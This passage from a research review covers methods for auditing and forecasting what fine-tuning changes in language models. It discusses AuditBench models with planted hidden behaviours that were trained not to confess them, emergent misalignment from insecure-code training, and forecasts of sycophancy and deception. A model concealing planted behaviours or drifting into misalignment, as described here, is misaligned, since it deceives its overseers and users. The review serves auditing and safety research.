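The idea came from the adapters in AuditBench, whose matrices mostly had stable ranks between 1 and 2. At a stable rank below 2, the strongest direction accounts for more than half of the squared norm. The post hypothesises that this direction contains the planted behaviour, while weaker ones contain the effects of training the model not to confess.

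Truncation had a success rate of 85% to 98% for AuditBench models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on chat transcripts. That is no better than ordinary questioning, which succeeds on about 40% of the transcript models. One reason may be that removing the suppression can't recover confessions a model wouldn't have made anyway. Before they were trained not to confess, the transcript models did so only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document models.

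The post calls its explanation speculative, and the results don't confirm it. Truncation also makes the whole update smaller, which might weaken the suppression more than the behaviour. Shrinking ΔW evenly, without removing any directions, would help distinguish these explanations.

The method also worked less well when fine-tuning had introduced many behaviours. On the model with 52 reward-model biases, the agent identified none of them using only the strongest direction, and three using the strongest two or three. The method truncates every matrix at once, so it can recover a behaviour but can't show which layer is responsible for it. All of these tests used LoRA, so it is uncertain whether the method works after full fine-tuning, which usually spreads ΔW over more directions.

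A conference version, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adds a method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-token scores. The method matched truncation on AuditBench without using the weights, and it still worked when a model prompted to be safe replaced the base model. As with *Diff Mining*, the outputs seem to contain much of the information that auditors look for in the weights.

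### Detecting fine-tuning from the weights

Some methods classify a model from its weights without running it. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares a model's weight changes with those of reference fine-tunes, only some of which were trained to comply with harmful requests. In one test, a harmful fine-tune scored higher than a harmless one about 99% of the time. The method gives only a single score for harmful training, so it can't identify an unexpected behaviour or a particular layer, and it depends on having suitable reference models.

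In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) work without even the base model. They turn a transformer into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and train another neural network to read it. As with LoRA adapters, different weights can compute the same function, and their graphs represent many of these equivalent versions in the same way.

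One study trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia, applying LoRA to a random selection of weight matrices. From the final weights alone, the best graph network could tell whether a model had been fine-tuned with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for an ordinary network that read the weights as one long list. A related version of the graph network was 95.2% accurate at identifying which weights had changed, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary network, which is about the score for labelling every weight as unchanged.

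This is the only method here that locates the weight changes, but it doesn't identify what the model learned. An auditor with the base model could find the changed weights exactly by subtraction, so the graph network is useful mainly when the base model is missing. Wolanowsky and colleagues tested it only on models with 3 to 5 million parameters, all fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so they haven't yet shown that it can detect fine-tuning on other data or in models of practical size.

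## Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning before training

All the methods in the previous section start with a model that has already been fine-tuned. It is harder to predict which behaviours will change, and which layers will be responsible, from only the base model, the training data and the settings.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems by Anwar and colleagues, warns that fine-tuning can generalise in unpredictable ways. In one study it cites, neither accuracy on familiar data nor a few training examples from a new setting predicted how well a reward model would do in that setting. The survey asks for a "fine-grained understanding" of what fine-tuning changes and for benchmarks of how it generalises, but none of its questions about fine-tuning is about forecasting those changes layer by layer. *Open Problems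 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats understanding these changes mainly as a way to debug side effects after they appear.

### The first-order forecast

The simplest forecast uses two gradients from the base model. Let L be the training loss and B a number that measures a behaviour, such as the log probability of refusing a dangerous request. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes the weights of layer l by −η∇ₗL, where ∇ₗL is the loss gradient for that layer. If the step is small, B changes by about its own gradient times the change in the weights. Adding up the layers gives

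change in B ≈ −η × (sum over layers of ∇ₗB · ∇ₗL).

The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each layer's term is the predicted contribution of that layer to the change. This is the same approximation as first-order weight attribution, but with a predicted weight change instead of a measured one.

Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, and η = 0.1. The table also shows the first step of Adam, which uses only the sign of the gradient and so moves every weight by about the same distance.

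| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Behaviour gradient | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Weight change, gradient descent | −0.2 | −0.05 | |
| Resulting change in B | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Weight change, Adam | −0.1 | −0.1 | |
| Resulting change in B | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

With gradient descent, layer 1 moves four times as far as layer 2, but layer 2 accounts for 0.05 of the 0.07 change. Fisher scores, which some researchers use to choose which layers to train, would rank layer 1 higher because they are based only on the training loss. With Adam, layer 2's share rises from 71% to 91%, so a forecast of how much each layer contributes has to include the optimiser. Forecasting gets harder after the first step because Adam's updates depend on running averages of earlier gradients.

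Forecasts from the initial gradients can also become less accurate over long training, because the gradients change as the weights do. In the earlier example of y = w₁ × w₂, fine-tuning raised both weights from 1 to 3. A forecast from the initial gradients would be a rise of 4 in the output, but the actual rise was 8. The loss gradient also shrinks once a model fits its data, and the weights then hardly move, however many steps remain.

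Linearised fine-tuning treats the gradients of the model's outputs as fixed at their starting values throughout training. The effect of a training example on another output then depends on how closely the two outputs' gradients match. Researchers can compute this match, called the neural tangent kernel, before training.

Huang and colleagues' theory of how alignment changes makes the weaker assumption that the relative pattern of these matches stays roughly stable. The evidence they cite comes from full fine-tuning of base models over limited training. In their formula, a small update's effect at each token is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the finished response will be aligned. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so, other things being equal, the same update would have about 1/25 of the effect on a behaviour that is already nearly certain.

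### Testing the forecast on emergent misalignment

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a first-order forecast on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on two datasets from Betley and colleagues. Both contain the same insecure code, but in the second the user requests it for educational purposes. In the original work, the first dataset caused broad misalignment and the second largely didn't.

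To measure the behaviour, Nadaf collected 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to the training data, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned one of similar length. The "margin" is the log probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Unlike a count of bad answers, the margin has a gradient, and it can change even when the model never writes a misaligned answer.

The forecast required no fine-tuning. Nadaf computed the loss gradient on 64 training examples, kept the sign of each entry to get Adam's first step, and took the inner product of that step with the margin's gradient. A positive result means the first step should make the misaligned answer relatively more likely. The table gives the result as a cosine similarity averaged over the 195 pairs.

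| Direction of the weight change | Similarity to the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the educational twin | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Complete weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.0028–0.0037 |

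Insecure code scored higher than its educational counterpart in 69% of the 75 groups of prompts. The difference is reliable but small, at about 7% of the level the two datasets share. Harmless chat scored higher than either, so a high score doesn't mean that a dataset is dangerous. The three models in the last row became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, yet their complete weight changes had the lowest similarity of any real training. The direction of the first training step is evidently a poor predictor of the direction of the complete weight change.

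Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each code dataset with three random seeds and measured the margin at six checkpoints, from step 20 to step 375. Across the 75 groups, the forecast's correlation with the actual movement was 0.77 to 0.80, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation. The correlation was just as strong at step 20 as at the end. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the pattern was set at the start of training.

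The later checkpoints add less evidence than they seem to. On insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 at step 20, the first measurement, and by 39.5 at step 375, so about 95% of the movement happened before the first measurement. A first-order forecast, taken literally, predicts that the margin keeps rising with every step. The reading predicted which prompts would move more than others, but Nadaf fitted the size of the movement to the results.

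Most of the prediction was also not specific to the task. The reading from one dataset predicted the other's results nearly as well as its own, and the educational data raised the average margin by 35.0, almost as much as the insecure code. The forecast mainly identifies prompts where the model is easy to shift. When Nadaf had the fine-tuned models write their own answers, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A prediction based on the small difference in first steps would have wrongly picked the insecure code as the dataset that causes more misaligned answers.

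First-order forecasts for separate datasets also add up when the datasets are mixed, but the real effects may not. Nadaf trained one adapter on bad data from four subjects and compared it with the sum of four adapters, each trained on one subject's portion. Joint training raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 128, compared with 116 for the sum. But joint training had the smaller effect when measured by the full margin, and it did not reliably produce a higher rate of misaligned answers than training on one subject.

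### Which layers emergent misalignment involves

Nadaf's forecast adds up the contributions of all the weights, so it doesn't identify specific layers. In a separate part of the study, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice before fine-tuning, once with a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once with one describing a careful writer. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each subject, pooled over layers 12 to 35 of 48.

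These four-dimensional "persona subspaces" had an overlap score of 0.51 out of 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Writing style doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since about 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for style.

For the interventions, Nadaf used versions of the subspace extracted separately at layers 18, 24 and 30.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
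| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed instead | 27.5% |
| Weight updates along the subspace blocked (26.7% without blocking) | 26.6% |
| Subspace added to the untrained model, at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

In the second row, the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the result is not the complete success it appears to be. Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. Removing it from an already trained model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

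The two kinds of blocking were not exactly comparable, because Nadaf trained fewer kinds of matrix in the weight experiment. Still, the results suggest that the behaviour can depend on particular activations in the middle layers without depending on weight changes that write directly to those activations. Nadaf also removed the persona component from the weight changes of finished models. It made up only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment. Nadaf chose layers 18, 24 and 30 beforehand, so the successful interventions don't show that these layers matter more than others.

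In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at every layer: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and one further trained on insecure code. Giordani averaged the activations over the first 64 tokens of the answers in the insecure-code data, then subtracted the base model's average from the instruction-tuned model's. This gave an "alignment direction" for each layer, and Giordani measured how far each model's activations lay along it.

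The misaligned model was close to the instruction-tuned one in the early layers, but from the middle layers onwards it became more like the base model. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code wears away earlier alignment instead of adding a new behaviour. Consistent with this, the base and misaligned models gave a harmful answer similar probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one.

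The layer profile is weaker evidence than it looks, because many harmless fine-tunes also change activations more in later layers. Giordani didn't measure a harmless fine-tune the same way, though a model trained on the educational twin would have been an obvious choice. The measurement also used the misaligned model's own training data, and a fine-tuned model should differ most from its starting point on the text it was trained on. Finally, measuring along a single direction between the base and instruction-tuned models can't show how far the misaligned model moved in other directions.

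Giordani also compared gradients on identical code with ordinary and educational prompts, and found that the two sets were often unrelated or opposed. This seems to contradict Nadaf, whose readings for the two datasets correlated at 0.99. The difference may be partly because Giordani centred the gradients before comparing them. If that meant subtracting the average over both datasets, gradients of 10 and 9 would become 0.5 and −0.5, so two nearly equal gradients would look opposed. Giordani also used the weights of only one matrix, the attention output in the last layer.

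Both studies point to the middle layers, then, but neither forecast that they would be involved, and neither located the weight changes responsible.

### Forecasting behaviour from the training data

Other researchers forecast what a model will do without predicting which layers will change. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this dataset increase this kind of misbehaviour?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception. The test set pairs the five most capable models with datasets that were absent from the forecaster's training.

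They score forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which misbehaviour increased gets a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.653 |
| Model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Leading model given four numerical signals | 0.785 |
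| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

The regression used four signals. Two were a language model's ratings of how coherently the dataset pushes towards the misbehaviour in question and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour in general. The other two were how often that misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tunes and how often the target model already shows it. Of the two ratings, the regression relied almost entirely on breadth, so it may be better at recognising a harmful dataset than at predicting which kind of harm will follow.

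Chen and colleagues also report a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always answering "22%" would score about 0.17. The forecaster beats that, but by less than the AUROC might suggest. The outcomes were measured with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove risky training examples, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

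Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict the effects of fine-tuning from the model's activations instead of a reader's judgement. Before any fine-tuning, they run the model on the candidate data, average the last token's activation at each layer, and add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The datasets in their main test contained no obvious mention of the subject that training on them would make the model favour. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

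| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right but badly underestimates the change, and the last is wrong altogether. Training on a control dataset with no intended bias also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the fall was probably caused by fine-tuning in general rather than anything specific to the New York data. The researchers tried multipliers from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so the close forecasts may overstate how well the method predicts. A real forecast would require choosing the multiplier before seeing the outcome.

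Forecasts can also start from the features of sparse autoencoders. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups these features into broader concepts, uses the concepts to hypothesize what a model will learn from a dataset, and tests the hypotheses with a training run.

A forecast can be poor because the method is weak or because the outcome is mostly chance. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, separated these possibilities for mathematics. The study compared 18 training runs, most of them using reinforcement learning, from two base models on competition problems that the base models rarely solved. Separate groups of runs from the same base model largely agreed on which problems improved. From this agreement, Duan calculated a "noise ceiling" of about 0.9, which is the highest correlation any forecast could be expected to reach.

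The signals available before training included the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's success rate. For the first base model, the best signal had a correlation of 0.52 with the outcome, and the highest achievable correlation was 0.95, so the signal captured 0.52² / 0.95², or 30%, of the predictable variation. For the second, the best signal captured 24%.

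The gains from one existing fine-tune of the same base model predicted those from a new, unrelated run better than all the advance signals combined. The correlations were 0.52 and 0.34 in the two base models, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined signals. Some of the agreement between runs came from subtracting the same estimate of the base model's score from both. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those of the best advance signals.

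### What a convincing forecast of layers would need

Before training, researchers should write down which layers they forecast, which meaning of "where" they intend, and what would count as a failed forecast. They should forecast the behaviour just as specifically. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) asks a language model to predict changes from a dataset alone, and its prompt treats an archaic first-person voice as a better prediction than a vague change in writing style.

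Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, show the value of recording predictions before each experiment and reporting the ones that fail. They used four methods to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B not to change their answers because of hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They expected a method that trains on the model's own unhinted answers to transfer best to new kinds of hint in Gemma, but a reinforcement learning method transferred better. The training worked less well in Gemma when the hint came after the answer options, so they predicted a drop of at least 0.30 for every method in Llama. The drop was only 0.23 for the reinforcement learning method.

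Testing on a new model matters because results from one model may not carry over to another. In Duan's study, the two base models' gains on the same problems had a correlation of only 0.25. The test should also include unfamiliar tasks or behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does this for a related problem, predicting how adding a vector to a model's activations will affect other behaviours. Its method learns only from ordinary runs of the model and doesn't use the measured side effects of the test behaviours to make the forecast.

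A forecast of layers also has to beat a generic profile, the average pattern from earlier fine-tunes. Suppose researchers divide a model into three blocks and measure how much each contributes to a new behaviour:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier fine-tunes | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Forecast for the new fine-tune | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Measured in the new fine-tune | 15% | 30% | 55% |

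The generic profile, which uses no information about the new data, has a correlation of almost 1 with the result, compared with 0.79 for the forecast. Repeating the fine-tune with different seeds would show how much of the remaining difference could be predicted.

Researchers then have to confirm the location by intervening on the model. Gupta and colleagues came close to doing this. They copied the trained models' attention weights into the original model, one of four blocks at a time. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer. For the two methods that train on activations or attention patterns, copying either block before these heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the block after them reproduced at most 8%. However, the methods don't all train the same parts of the model, so their designers had partly decided where the changes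 could occur.

A full test would compare the predicted layers with an equal number of random ones. It would also both copy the change into the base model and undo it in the fine-tuned model. In Gupta's experiment, each of the two early blocks could produce about half the improvement or more by itself, so undoing only one might leave much of the new behaviour in place.
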